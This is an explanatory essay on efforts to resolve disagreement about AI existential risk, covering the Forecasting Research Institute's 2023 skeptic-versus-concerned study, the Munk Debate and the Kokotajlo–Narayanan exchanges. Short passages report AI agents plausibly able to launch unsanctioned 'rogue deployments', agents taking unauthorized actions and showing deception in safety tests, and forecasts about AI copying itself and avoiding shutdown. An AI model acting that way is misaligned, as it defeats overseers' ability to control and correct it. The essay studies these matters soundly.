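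In a journal article (abstract on the Wharton School's page *Philip Eyrikson Tetlock*), Karger and colleagues wrote that the result would be puzzling if the participants had been weighing evidence as probability theory requires, but less so if people look for evidence that confirms what they already think, especially on questions where nobody will soon prove them wrong. The people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years, and they overestimated how worried others were.

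Some readers had a simpler explanation. Scott Alexander suspected that many participants were new to the arguments about AI and extinction, and that they had too little time to absorb them in a couple of months while also considering a dozen other questions. The institute designed the 2023 project partly to test this.

### Eleven skeptics and eleven worried experts

The skeptics were nine superforecasters and two experts who had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1 percent in the tournament and explained their reasons well. The concerned group were AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew the subject. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, suggested the first candidates for the concerned group.

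The main question was whether AI would cause an "existential catastrophe" by 2100. This meant either human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, with fewer than a million people alive or a world economy smaller than $1 trillion a year.

Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other group. The pair summarized each other's views and then tried to think of cruxes, usually with a moderator asking follow-up questions. Between calls, participants argued on a private forum. The skeptics also read a series of essays by Holden Karnofsky and could question AI risk experts in three seminars. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

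Participants and staff came up with about 250 possible cruxes. The researchers turned the most promising into 33 forecasting questions, on which participants spent about ten minutes each, and four on which they spent about an hour. Almost all concerned whether an event would happen by 2030. For each event, participants gave its probability and their credence in an existential catastrophe if it happened. The researchers then calculated the credence this implied if it didn't happen.

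Over eight weeks, the skeptics' median estimate rose from 0.10 to 0.12 percent, and the concerned participants' median fell from 25 to 20 percent. The gap between the two groups, the simplest measure of whether they resolved their disagreement, narrowed by about five points, almost entirely because the concerned participants lowered their estimates. The skeptics' average estimate also fell, from 0.54 to 0.46 percent, even though their median rose.

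Even the concerned group's change owed little to the skeptics. Six of its members lowered their estimates and none raised theirs. Three of the six credited how governments and the public responded to AI risk that spring, just after OpenAI released GPT-4. One of these three went from 60 to 30 percent, partly for this reason. Only one member cited a better understanding of a topic the groups had discussed, how often other species died out after humans arrived.

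Rosenberg and colleagues considered four explanations for why the disagreement lasted:

- The groups had not engaged enough, or did not understand each other's arguments.
- They expected different things to happen by 2030.
- They expected different things to happen later.
- They disagreed about something more basic than AI.

### They understood each other

At the end of the project, the researchers asked everyone for the three best arguments on each side. The skeptics argued that many things would have to go wrong in a short time, that killing every human is hard, and that theoretical arguments deserve little weight without real examples. The concerned participants attributed the same arguments to the skeptics. The skeptics correctly reported that the other side thought alignment was hard, progress was fast and AI companies had incentives to be careless. One skeptic, Blake (all names are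 aliases), wrote as a concerned participant, complaining of the skeptics' "smug dismissiveness".

The skeptics did overestimate how much the concerned participants relied on one argument, that people should prepare for terrible outcomes even if these are unlikely. The skeptics often listed it, but the concerned participants seldom used it, presumably because they didn't think the outcome was unlikely.

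This test was weaker than a full ideological Turing test, because nobody had to pick out impostors and the researchers themselves judged how well the lists matched. Some participants complained that the other group misunderstood them, and three of the 11 concerned participants were dissatisfied with the skeptics. A person can list an argument correctly without seeing why anyone finds it convincing, which was roughly Richard Ngo's position after weeks of talking to Eliezer Yudkowsky. Still, the experiments on Brexit and American parties had not shown whether people could explain an opponent's view on a subject as unfamiliar as AI. After dozens of hours, these participants could do so, though they still disagreed about the risk by a factor of more than a hundred.

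### How to score a crux

A question is a poor crux if the answer would hardly change your mind, or if you are already nearly sure what it is. The researchers therefore scored each question by how much a person should expect to learn from it.

They measured uncertainty by entropy. For a credence p, this is H(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p), which is zero when p is 0 or 1 and highest when it is 0.5. If U is an existential catastrophe and C is the possible crux, the score is the expected fall in entropy:

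value of information = H(P(U)) − [P(C) × H(P(U|C)) + P(not C) × H(P(U|not C))]

An oracle who reveals whether the catastrophe will happen would be the best possible informant, because the answer would remove all of the uncertainty, H(P(U)). Dividing a question's score by H(P(U)) therefore gives the question's value as a fraction of the oracle's.

Rosenberg and colleagues illustrated typical results with two imaginary people. Each gives their crux a 20 percent chance of coming true:

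| | Risk now | If the crux comes true | If it doesn't | Share of the oracle's value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned | 25% | 6.2% | 29.7% | about 5% |
| Skeptic | 1% | 3.37% | 0.41% | nearly 10% |

The concerned person's crux would lower their credence if it came true, while the skeptic's would raise theirs. Each person's two possible credences, weighted by probability, average to their present one: 0.2 × 6.2 + 0.8 × 29.7 = 25, and 0.2 × 3.37 + 0.8 × 0.41 = 1. The concerned person will move by 7.5 points on average and the skeptic by just under one. The skeptic's crux still has the better relative score, because entropy is sensitive to proportional changes in small probabilities. The researchers wanted this because they thought a move from 0.1 to 0.2 percent often matters more than one from 15 to 18 percent.

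These figures are for the median participant in each group, using whichever question was best for that person. Someone with either group's figures would not cross 50 percent, and so would not have a crux by Duncan Sabien's strict definition. But someone deciding whether to support a costly safety measure could well act differently at 6 percent than at 30 percent.

The skeptics' low starting estimates limited how far any question could be expected to move them. Someone who gives a catastrophe a 0.1 percent chance cannot consistently see more than a one-in-ten chance of later raising that estimate to 1 percent, or more than a one-in-200 chance of raising it to 20 percent. Such a person must therefore consider any event that would bring them to the concerned group's view very unlikely.

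### The best shared crux

The researchers also calculated how much the answer to each question should shrink the disagreement between two people. In principle, one answer could remove nearly all of it. In their example, Alice puts the risk at 1 percent and Bob puts it at 40 percent. Both think catastrophe is likely if AI makes the economy grow explosively by 2030 and very unlikely otherwise, but Alice gives such growth a 1 percent chance and Bob gives it 44 percent. Once they knew whether it had happened, they would agree almost completely.

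No real pair of median participants had anything like this. The best shared crux was whether METR or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that the most advanced models could devise effective strategies for copying themselves, acquire resources, and avoid being switched off when operating "in the wild". METR, then called ARC Evals, tests AI models for dangerous abilities. This was the best shared crux for 49 of the 121 possible pairs of one skeptic and one concerned participant, counting both the ten-minute and the one-hour versions.

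The researchers worked through the calculation for Blake and a concerned participant called Yael, whose result was the median among these pairs:

| | Chance that evaluators find the abilities | Risk now | Risk if they do | Risk if they don't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blake | 15% | 0.20% | 0.22% | 0.196% |
| Yael | 31.5% | 22.9% | 30.5% | 19.4% |

The gap between them is now 22.7 points. It would grow to about 30.3 if evaluators found the abilities and shrink to 19.2 if they didn't. To weight these outcomes, the researchers took the geometric mean of the two people's odds, which gives a 22 percent chance that evaluators find the abilities. They reported an expected gap of 21.48 points, a reduction of 5.35 percent. That percentage comes from their entropy-based measure of disagreement, and they seem to have applied it to the gap in points. Averaging the two gaps directly gives 0.22 × 30.3 +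 0.78 × 19.2, or about 21.7. Either way, the best question they found would reduce the gap by about one point on average.

Blake and Yael should expect different reductions in the gap between their estimates. By Yael's own probabilities, the expected gap is still 22.7, because she can't expect to become less worried on average. By Blake's, it is 20.9, because he thinks it more likely that evaluators will find nothing and Yael will become less worried. Blake's estimate hardly depends on the answer, so nearly all the change would be in Yael's, and the question is a crux for her at most.

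Other skeptics would have reacted more strongly. The median skeptic would have raised their forecast from 0.1 to 1 percent if evaluators found the abilities, but gave that finding only a 1 percent chance. A skeptic called James said he would not worry much because the models might barely have the abilities and might have no goal of harming anyone, and because the discovery would probably make people strengthen their safeguards. Some concerned participants would have found the result reassuring, because evaluators would have caught the danger in time.

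### Each side waited for different news

The questions that would tell one group most usually told the other little. These are the groups' median estimates of existential risk, depending on what happens by 2030:

| Event | Concerned: if it happens / if not | Skeptics: if it happens / if not |
|---|---|---|
| At least three of five named alignment researchers halve their estimates of the risk | 6% / 32% | 0.1% / 0.1% |
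| A theoretical solution to alignment persuades most people who have studied it | 2% / 24% | 0.1% / 0.1% |
| Two major powers fight a declared war for a year | 40% / 19% | 0.2% / 0.12% |
| The median superforecaster gives extinction from AI at least a 5% chance | 28% / 17% | 1% / 0.02% |
| Top superforecasters are over 90% sure that technology able to cause extinction will exist by 2100 | 25% / 25% | 0.75% / 0.19% |

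Apart from the METR question, then, Gregory Lewis's prediction that shared cruxes would be rare did well.

Both groups would learn most if people like themselves changed their minds. Four of the five named researchers (Paul Christiano, Richard Ngo, Rohin Shah and Nate Soares) had taken part in the 2021 conversations, but seven of the nine skeptics who answered the question would ignore their change of mind. One skeptic, called Gus, said these researchers seemed to think very differently, so the effect would depend on why they had changed their minds. Learning the answer to the question would be expected to widen the typical gap between the groups. A concerned participant called Riley, who put the risk at 30 percent, would raise that estimate to about 34 percent if the researchers didn't change their minds, while a skeptic called Claire would stay near zero either way.

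This need not be tribal. If you trust someone's reasoning, their change of mind suggests that they have seen good evidence, and the researchers thought most participants meant it that way. But it limits what a public debate can achieve, because a skeptic may learn little from watching an alignment researcher concede a point.

Several popular topics were not cruxes for the median person in either group, including whether the US economy would grow by an average of 4 percent a year until 2030 and whether the US government would require testing of AI systems before release. Ten participants said that world economic growth above 15 percent in some year before 2070 would make catastrophe more likely, eight said it would make it less likely, and four said it would make no difference. In both groups, some took such growth as a sign that people could control powerful AI, and others as a sign that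 AI had become powerful enough to be dangerous. Settling whether AI will cause explosive growth might therefore leave people just as divided about the risk.

### The next thousand years

The groups agreed more about the distant future. The median skeptic gave a 90 percent chance that by 2100 AI would outperform people in more than 95 percent of economically relevant kinds of mental work, and the median concerned participant gave 88 percent. But the skeptics expected a long delay between such AI and AI that runs the world. They mentioned tasks that would still need people, slow progress in robotics, and the possibility that society would choose not to use powerful systems widely. The median concerned participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, while the median skeptic expected this in 2450.

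The researchers also asked about a wider set of bad outcomes over the next thousand years, including extinction, the loss of half the population and very low human well-being. The concerned group gave these a 40 percent chance and the skeptics 30. The concerned group placed nearly all of its probability before 2100. The skeptics gave 7.6 percent for the period before 2100, 12 percent for the century after it and 20 percent for the rest of the millennium. (These are separate medians, so they don't add up to 30.)

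A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's online summary objected to the focus on extinction, which the reader thought was perhaps five times less likely than other extremely bad outcomes. How the outcome was defined explains some of the gap between the skeptics and the concerned group. The median skeptic gave a 1 percent chance that AI would kill more than 60 percent of humanity within a five-year period before 2100, ten times the figure for existential catastrophe. But the concerned group's median was 32 percent, so most of the disagreement remained.

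The agreement about the next thousand years could easily be superficial. It covers many different outcomes, and two people can both say 30 or 40 percent about the year 3000 for unrelated reasons. But it shows that "skeptic" is a misleading name for people who expect very powerful AI this century and see a substantial chance that things eventually go badly. Several of them considered even a 1 percent risk far too high. They might support some of the same precautions as the concerned group while still disagreeing with it about the facts.

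### What has to go right

A concerned participant called Teshi noticed that skeptics multiplied the probabilities of the things that must go wrong for humanity to die out, while concerned participants multiplied the probabilities of the things that must go right for it to survive.

Suppose two people agree that five independent things each have an even chance of going well. One thinks extinction requires all five to go badly, and so puts its probability at 3 percent. The other thinks survival requires all five to go well, and so puts the probability of extinction at 97 percent. They could search through all five without finding a crux, because they disagree about whether one success is enough to prevent extinction or one failure is enough to cause it.

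The groups also started from different comparisons. Skeptics thought the world usually changes slowly, and distrusted theories about how something unprecedented would unfold. The concerned group thought of the large animals that disappeared from most continents after humans arrived. Both accepted that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, but they disagreed about whether the extraordinary claim was that AI would kill everyone or that people would survive alongside something much smarter than themselves. Hanson and Yudkowsky had disagreed in much the same way in 2008.

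Rosenberg and colleagues could not say where these habits of thought came from, but suggested that training, personality and social incentives might all contribute. They also had only general impressions of how the habits affected the forecasts. A person who distrusts long theoretical arguments may have learned to do so from seeing many of them fail, and someone else could examine those failures as evidence. The project didn't test whether people who rely on such arguments forecast better or worse.

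### How much the test can show

The test's most serious weakness is that it had no comparison group, such as another 22 people who spent the same eight weeks reading or arguing however they liked. Without one, nobody can tell whether searching for cruxes helped, hindered or made no difference.

Other adversarial collaborations, in which scientists with rival theories design a study together, offer a comparison. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* (2025), Isch, Clark and Tetlock asked 29 scholars who had completed one whether anyone's beliefs had changed. About 34 percent said yes, 24 percent said no and 41 percent said it was complicated. Lasting disagreement about AI is therefore not very unusual, although those scholars had new data to argue about, while the 22 participants in the AI study mostly had each other's opinions.

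The sample was also small and not random. The researchers chose people who disagreed and could discuss their disagreement well, and more ordinary skeptics might have been easier or harder to persuade. The reading and seminars went mainly to the skeptics, so the project was better designed to test whether they would become worried than whether the others would become less worried.

The participants also didn't follow CFAR's procedure. They worked remotely, and each had only about four one-hour calls with people from the other group, which in total is about as much time as Eli Tyre set aside for a single conversation. Tyre would have had them treat the METR question as a new disagreement and look for a crux beneath it, such as why Yael thought the abilities were twice as likely as Blake did. The Forecasting Research Institute has asked whether fewer people, more time and in-person meetings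 would work better.

The 2030 limit made the questions useful to forecasters but excluded many possible double cruxes. The two groups clearly disagreed about whether advanced AI would tend to develop dangerous goals and whether killing everyone would remain difficult. Either disagreement might explain far more than 5 percent of the gap. People can study such claims without waiting for an event to settle them, but the researchers had no way to score them. The researchers also didn't ask what would happen if several surprising events occurred together.

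Finally, the scores depend on people knowing how they would react to things that haven't happened. One question was whether AI would kill people in two separate events by 2030, with the number of deaths rising. After thinking for ten minutes, the median concerned participant said this would raise the risk to 37 percent. After an hour on a similar question, the median was 17 percent if the event happened, which was lower than if it didn't. Concerned participants also said that particular new policies would not change their estimates much, but three of them lowered their estimates during the project because politicians had started to pay attention.

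### What has happened since

Most of the 2023 questions remain open until 2030. One, about AI solving new mathematical problems, appears to be settled, because Levent Alpöge and Claude produced a computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026. The skeptics had given this a 20 percent chance and the concerned group 10 percent, and neither group expected it to change their view of the risk much.

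The METR question is partly answered. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR studied the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally. In its *Progress Report* (2026), METR concluded that these agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", agents running without human knowledge or permission. They could not have kept it going if the company had made a determined effort to shut it down. The agents therefore still lacked the third ability in the 2023 question, avoiding being switched off, but METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become much more plausible within months.

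The best shared crux was expected to bring the groups together mainly because evaluators would probably find nothing, which would reassure the concerned group. But if evaluators do find all three abilities by 2030, Blake and Yael would be further apart than when they started. The gap between the group medians would be 24 points, barely smaller than the original 24.9, even though the median skeptic's estimate of the risk would be ten times as high.

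Two other 2023 questions concerned AI systems seeking power. Stokel-Walker (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* that agents in a British evaluation had taken unauthorized actions online. In September, METR's president discussed incidents involving AI agents before a US Senate subcommittee (*Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*, 2026). But METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had taken egregious steps to gain long-term power. One of the questions also required an attempt by developers to disable or destroy an expensive system because of such behavior, so incidents alone would not settle it.

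More is known about the earlier tournament, because 38 of its 172 questions had been settled by September 2025. On four measures of AI progress, including the gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7 percent, while experts had given them 24.6 percent. Yet the Forecasting Research Institute found the two groups about equally accurate overall, partly because experts had been even more overoptimistic than superforecasters about green technology. People who had forecast well in the short term were neither more nor less worried about the long term than those who had forecast badly.

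The skeptics' side underestimated how fast AI would progress, but this doesn't show that it was wrong about the danger. The skeptics in the 2023 project already expected AI to outperform people at most mental work by 2100, and they based their low estimates of the risk on what they expected to happen afterward. Faster progress should worry skeptics who were counting on a long delay, but it matters less to those who think AI will have no reason to kill anyone.

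The Forecasting Research Institute has continued this kind of work with other people. METR (2025) and the institute asked eight experts and ten superforecasters how various test results would change their forecasts of AI speeding up its own development. The institute also runs a three-year panel that tracks the forecasts of experts, superforecasters and the public. Nobody seems to have asked the original 22 whether they have changed their minds. Since they recorded in 2023 how each event would change their estimates, a new survey could show whether they update as they said they would.

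## Use and refusal of the norms outside the community

The Forecasting Research Institute paid skeptics to spend dozens of hours looking for cruxes. Most critics of AI risk never get such an offer, and many have never heard of double crux. They may still have picked up the community's vocabulary, or learned one of its procedures from a class or software. They may also be willing to say what would change their minds, even to people who share few of their assumptions, without knowing that this has a name.

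### Where the words went

"Steelman" has spread furthest. In the undated post *The steel man*, a software blogger describes first hearing the term on a podcast by the author Sam Harris. The blogger took it to mean a stronger version of an opponent's argument than the opponent could have made, and thought that refuting it would strengthen your own position.

Some writers outside the community give steelmanning a different meaning or purpose. The economist Arnold Kling, writing about journalists in *Who gets to restrict speech?*, treats "steel-manning" as another name for "cognitive empathy", or trying to understand what someone else is thinking. Yudkowsky had called steelmanning the wrong tool for that. *The Discipline of the Steelman* (2026), an essay on rhetoric, defines the term much as LessWrong does, but recommends the practice partly because it makes a speaker more credible, a reason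 that could appeal even to someone with no interest in whether the other side is right.

People inside the community have also come to use "steelman" more loosely. In June 2026 Liron Shapira of Doom Debates told an audience at LessOnline, a rationalist conference in Berkeley, that "godlike" AI was coming soon, and invited challengers. According to the transcript Shapira published, the first challenger said he would "steelman the claim that it's not coming soon", then just argued for that claim. *In favor of steelmanning* reports, at second hand, that Yudkowsky had disowned steelmanning on Lex Fridman's podcast.

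"Crux" is harder to trace because it was already an ordinary English word, and people who write about AI policy may mean only "the main point" by it. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel told two guests that "a big crux" between them was how soon superintelligence would arrive. Karthik Tadepalli, who writes the newsletter Beyond Imitation, used the word more precisely in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027* (2026), arguing that a new report should not change a forecast if it doesn't bear on the "most cruxy" step. Both address audiences that follow AI closely, so their usage is weak evidence that the technical sense has reached governments or the wider press.

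### A lecture, a chatbot and a table

Double crux has spread much less. The philosopher Preston Greene gave a guest lecture on it on 12 May 2026, recorded in a set of student notes, Knowt's *Double Crux Lecture by Preston Greene*. The main example was the belief that spanking does little to make children behave in the long run. One possible reason for this belief, that spanking teaches children to comply out of fear instead of reasoning, turned out to be a crux, while another, that parents can easily find alternatives, did not.

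Greene taught two ways to find your own cruxes. One, similar to CFAR's fourth step, is to imagine that one of your reasons is false. The other is to imagine that somebody you love disagrees with you and that you want to agree with them, then ask what information you would need. Zack Davis would presumably dislike starting from a wish to agree, but it gives people a motive to look for weak points in their own view.

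The notes include no step for making a vague claim specific, the part that Tyre valued most. The students got 13 practice questions, such as whether advertising makes the world better and whether to spend a billion dollars on space exploration or on extending human life. None was about AI, so someone could learn the technique from Greene without hearing about the disputes that its inventors most wanted to settle.

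In 2024 the technique was also built into a chatbot called the Double Crux Bot. There seems to be no public record of how many people have used it.

The Unjournal, which arranges public reviews of research, has tried to connect the community's cruxes to academic work. Its *Forum Post Cruxes and Pivotal Questions Explorer* is a searchable table of about 39 posts from April 2024 to April 2026 in which people named a crux, said what would change their minds, or described a question that was holding up their work. Each entry includes reasons researchers might be able to make progress on the crux or question.

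This could be useful, because a crux doesn't help much until somebody investigates it, and the people best placed to investigate it may never read LessWrong. But so far every post in the table comes from the community's own forums, LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum. The Unjournal made the table in an hour or two with help from AI and called it an early version, and the announcement had no comments.

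### The Munk Debate

The best-known public debate between the two sides took place in Canada on 22 June 2023, on the motion "AI research and development poses an existential threat". Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, and the physicist Max Tegmark spoke for it. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, and Melanie Mitchell, who studies AI at the Santa Fe Institute, spoke against it. Each gave a six-minute opening statement and a short rebuttal, and then all four argued for about 40 minutes before closing.

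The audience at a Munk Debate votes before and after, and the side that gains votes wins. Karl von Wendt reports in *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk* (2023) that 67 percent supported the motion at the start and 33 percent opposed it. In the same poll, 92 percent said they were open to changing their minds, which the moderator called a possible record. The voting system failed at the end, so the organizers collected the second vote by email. They first showed a result of 61 to 39 and later published a final tally of 64 to 36. LeCun and Mitchell, who opposed the motion, won because their side had gained three percentage points, although most voters still supported the motion.

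Munk Debates (2023) announced that only 3 percent of the audience had changed their opinions, but the vote totals show only the net change. They would have been the same if 13 percent had turned against the motion and 10 percent had switched to supporting it. The number of people who answered the email is also unknown. If 500 did, and they were a fair sample of the audience, chance could have moved the result by about four points in either direction.

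One AI safety researcher who agreed with Bengio and Tegmark thought the speakers had talked past each other for much of the evening. LeCun said there was no existential threat because people would solve the problem. Bengio and Tegmark said people had to admit the threat in order to solve it. These positions can be compatible, just as one person may say that fire is no threat to a city with a good fire brigade, and another that fire is a threat the brigade contains.

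The speakers also kept returning to how soon dangerous AI might arrive and whether it would resemble ChatGPT, though the motion mentioned neither. Most people would call a large asteroid due to hit the Earth in 2123 an existential threat today, even though the impact was far off. Mitchell argued that talk of extinction distracts people from present harms such as bias and misinformation. That argument concerns what deserves attention, and it could be correct even if the risk of extinction were real. All four speakers mixed the question of whether AI was dangerous with that of what governments should do about it. CFAR's second step, operationalizing the claim, would have exposed most of these problems before anyone looked for a crux.

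Even then, LeCun and Mitchell would have needed separate conversations. LeCun thought AI more capable than people was possible and that he knew in outline how to make it obedient. If he had become convinced that his design would fail, he would probably have had to give up other arguments too, such as his claim that good people's AI would stop bad people's AI. Mitchell thought AI would remain less capable than people for a long time, so a flaw in LeCun's design would hardly have mattered to her. A sudden advance toward human-level AI, in turn, might not have worried LeCun. The format nonetheless put them on the same side of one motion.

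These cruxes were an opponent's guesses, and neither LeCun nor Mitchell had confirmed them. They covered only what might change LeCun's and Mitchell's minds, while a double crux would also have required the researcher to say what would change their own mind.

Von Wendt had expected Bengio and Tegmark to win easily. He complained that LeCun and Mitchell seemed unfamiliar with standard ideas in AI safety such as the orthogonality thesis, the claim that a highly intelligent AI could have almost any goal. His advice for next time was mostly about persuasion. For instance, he suggested pairing Bengio with someone more extreme, such as Yudkowsky, to make Bengio look moderate.

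Von Wendt had also misreported his own side. His summary presented an estimate of 10 to 50 percent as the chance of an existential catastrophe. A comment evidently by Bengio corrected him, explaining that the estimate was the chance of superhuman AI and came from a show of hands at a workshop. If a sympathetic listener who had watched the debate closely could make this mistake, many in the audience probably made worse ones.

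Another commenter thought LeCun and Mitchell had the best points, and that von Wendt's post showed LessWrong to be "an echo chamber". But the commenter moved toward Bengio's view during the debate, because LeCun and Mitchell said only things the commenter already knew and agreed with. People can learn more from the speaker they find less convincing, and a vote on who won would not measure this.

### Kokotajlo and Narayanan

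In 2024, for *Will Artificial Intelligence Kill Us All?* in the science magazine Undark, the journalist Brooke Borel interviewed two experts separately and then brought them together to look for common ground, without an audience or a vote. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left OpenAI that year, thought there was a 20 percent chance that AI would kill everyone and a 70 percent chance of some kind of catastrophe. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, answered no to the title question.

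Kokotajlo suggested that each of them describe the future he expected, to see where the two accounts diverged. Both thought AI might automate AI research. Narayanan saw a real chance of this within five or ten years, because he considered AI research one of the easiest jobs to automate. But he thought there was a huge gap between doing AI research and having the skills that thousands of other professions require. Kokotajlo expected automated researchers to close the gap by inventing AI that learns on the job as fast as people do. They had found something close to a crux within a few minutes, without either of them using the term.

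Kokotajlo then gave a 50 percent chance that AI able to do all economically valuable mental work would exist by the end of 2027. Narayanan put the chance for 2029 or 2030 at no more than 1 percent, and said he would find one in a million easier to believe than 50 percent. An onlooker who had trusted both men equally should favor Kokotajlo by at least fifty to one if such AI arrives by the end of 2027, and Narayanan by about two to one if it doesn't.

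Kokotajlo and Narayanan found it easier to agree on policy, as Narayanan had predicted. Both wanted laws requiring AI companies to report their progress and their systems' capabilities. They differed at first over alignment, which Kokotajlo thought would become essential once AI matched people. Narayanan answered that if we ever rely on alignment to keep us safe, "we've already lost". Kokotajlo liked this answer and wondered whether two years at OpenAI had lowered his standards.

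Both men said they had agreed more than they expected. The program's two hosts were onlookers. Anna Rothschild started with little worry about AI and ended slightly more scared. Borel had been more nervous and felt a little better afterward.

A year later Narayanan and Kokotajlo helped write a joint statement. Each had already co-written a widely read account of AI's future. Kokotajlo's group had published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI speeds up its own development and soon surpasses people at everything. Narayanan and his colleague Sayash Kapoor had published *AI as Normal Technology*, which argues that AI will change society gradually, as electricity and the internet did. In July 2025 members of both groups attended a two-day workshop at CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University, where they looked for strong disagreements about the next few years and were surprised to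 find none.

The AI researcher Nicholas Carlini then drafted a list of what they had in common, and the others rewrote it until they were satisfied that it represented their views. The result was *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues. It sets out 11 points of agreement, and mentions along the way what the two groups still disagree about:

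| Subject | What they agree on | What they still dispute |
|---|---|---|
| "Strong AGI", which can do virtually everything that top humans can | It probably won't arrive before 2029. If it arrives within ten years, AI will not have been a normal technology. | Whether it is likely within ten years, and whether a lab can build it without long experience in the real world. |
| Benchmarks | AI may match or beat experts on most existing tests by 2027 or 2028. | How much this reveals about AI's ability to do real jobs. |
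| Alignment | Nobody has solved it, and nobody should rely on it alone. | Whether other controls would still work on AI much more capable than people. |
| Policy | Companies should be open about safety and accept outside audits. Governments need more expertise. AI should not control critical systems now. | Whether people should ever hand important decisions to AI that has passed rigorous safety tests. |

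The first row contains a double crux. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that if strong AGI arrives within ten years, their view has failed. Kokotajlo's group accepts that AI will be a fairly normal technology until strong AGI is close. But this crux is almost as hard to settle as the original dispute, because the two groups predict much the same for the next few years and will see little evidence favoring either side before strong AGI arrives or fails to. Christiano and Yudkowsky had the same trouble in 2021. According to the notes in Asterisk, which published the statement, the groups are now working together on measurements that could distinguish the two futures sooner.

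Both sides have also said that their dispute goes deeper than any single claim. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply from Kokotajlo's group, the AI Futures Project, calls the disagreement "paradigmatic" and offers the group's "entire corpus" as its strongest response. Kapoor and Narayanan similarly attribute the difficulty to the two groups' different assumptions about how technology affects society, if the summary in daily.dev's *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* is accurate.

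Two groups known for their opposing views agreed on 11 points, including a cautious forecast that in early 2029 AI would still be unable to discover new science independently. Less than a year after the agreement, as Patel recounts in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), AI took 88 hours to solve one of the Millennium Prize problems, among the most famous in mathematics. The groups could reply that mathematics is not science, or that people chose the problem, but AI had begun to overtake their forecast almost immediately.

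These exchanges went better than the Munk Debate, but the choice of participants may be as much the reason as the format. Undark picked guests for a program about common ground, and Kokotajlo and Narayanan both enjoyed talking to opponents. Nobody has tested this by putting LeCun and Mitchell in Undark's studio, or Kokotajlo and Narayanan in front of a voting audience.

### Why people refuse

Critics can understand these norms and still have reasons not to follow them. The most obvious is that charity takes time, which some people have much more of than others. Someone who keeps politely asking for evidence can wear down an opponent, who then loses patience and looks like the unreasonable one. Internet users call this "sealioning", after a 2014 web comic.

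*Steelmanning as an especially insidious form of strawmanning* describes a similar trap. To object to being treated with contempt, the author first had to prove that it was happening. When the author gave specific examples, the other person drew only narrow conclusions from them, and the two then had a "very tedious argument" about whether any underlying contempt existed. This is one person's account, but it shows how a demand for careful argument can put all the work on whoever has the complaint.

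The philosopher J. P. Messina considers the political form of this objection in *Ethics in Conversation* (2022). Messina argues that people discussing public questions should respond to the reasons that others actually give. Critics reply that powerful people have long used calls for civility to silence those demanding their rights. Messina accepts this history and concludes that we should hold ourselves to the standard without enforcing it on others or making it a condition of being heard. When an argument attacks someone's self-respect, that person may justifiably walk away or show resentment, and everybody else then has more reason to engage.

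That seems right for AI as well. People who fear losing their jobs to AI should not have to study alignment before a company's researchers will answer them. Those researchers know the subject and are paid to think about it, so they can more easily find the best version of a badly put objection.

Mitchell had a different reason to refuse. If you think that discussing extinction takes attention away from people AI is already harming, then a long, charitable discussion of extinction does harm even if you win it. An opponent can fairly answer that society can worry about more than one problem, but politicians and newspapers have limited attention, and advocates on both sides compete for it. The better reply is to treat the question of which problem deserves more attention separately, since two people could discuss it even if they agreed about the size of each risk.

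Some disputes are about interests, so agreeing on the facts doesn't resolve them. Suppose a company and the public both accept that releasing a new model has a 1 percent chance of causing $100 billion of damage, most of which the public would bear. The expected damage is $1 billion. If the company would earn $500 million from the release, it will want to go ahead and the public will want it to stop. They have no crux to find because they already agree about the risk. A law that made the company pay for the damage would do more to settle the dispute than discussion would.

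But people are too quick to decide they are in this situation. Von Wendt wondered whether LeCun believed his own optimism or held it because of his job at Meta. Messina warns that we are likely to see more bad faith in our opponents than there is, because we are biased toward our own side. Even when an opponent is acting in bad faith, a good answer may help bystanders. And people with different interests can agree on a policy for different reasons. Kokotajlo wanted transparency laws so that the public would notice superintelligence coming, while Narayanan thought the same laws would help against more ordinary dangers.

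Others refuse because they think charity puts them at a disadvantage against opponents who don't reciprocate. Messina replies that ridiculed people tend to hold their views more firmly or hide them, and that rudeness provokes more rudeness, which hurts whichever side later loses power. Messina concedes that the research is too immature to settle the matter.

The community's vocabulary also puts some people off, because it marks its users as insiders. In August 2025 Zack Davis tried to explain the rationalist outlook to Cade Metz, a *New York Times* journalist who was writing a book about the movement's influence on AI companies. In letters he later published, Davis mostly used weather forecasts and sports betting to explain how people can assign probabilities to things that have never happened. He thought Metz had dismissed predictions of advanced AI as mere argument, and that doubting them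 was also an argument.

Metz answered that Davis had explained his position well, but that other people's positions were worth representing too. When they met in October, Davis complained that Metz kept saying "I get it" when he plainly didn't. Metz said he meant that he understood Davis's stance. One of Davis's friends then started dictating the conversation to a chatbot, hoping this would force everyone to be clear.

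Davis had a point, because people who understand a view should be able to restate it, as Dennett's first rule requires. But Metz was there to describe the movement and had not agreed to debate it, so he had no duty to name a crux of his own. People who insist that a reporter name one will probably seem strange to him. The jargon is easier to avoid. Narayanan and Kokotajlo managed without it, and Greene explained it to students in only a few sentences.

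As Tyre observed, conceding a crux in public can sound like conceding the whole point. In Undark's recording, for example, Kokotajlo described how AI might improve itself, and Narayanan said that all of it was possible. Kokotajlo later asked whether "possible" meant 10 percent or one in a million, and Narayanan explained that he had meant perhaps 1 percent for one of many unlikely steps. A listener who heard only his first answer would have thought he had conceded a lot.

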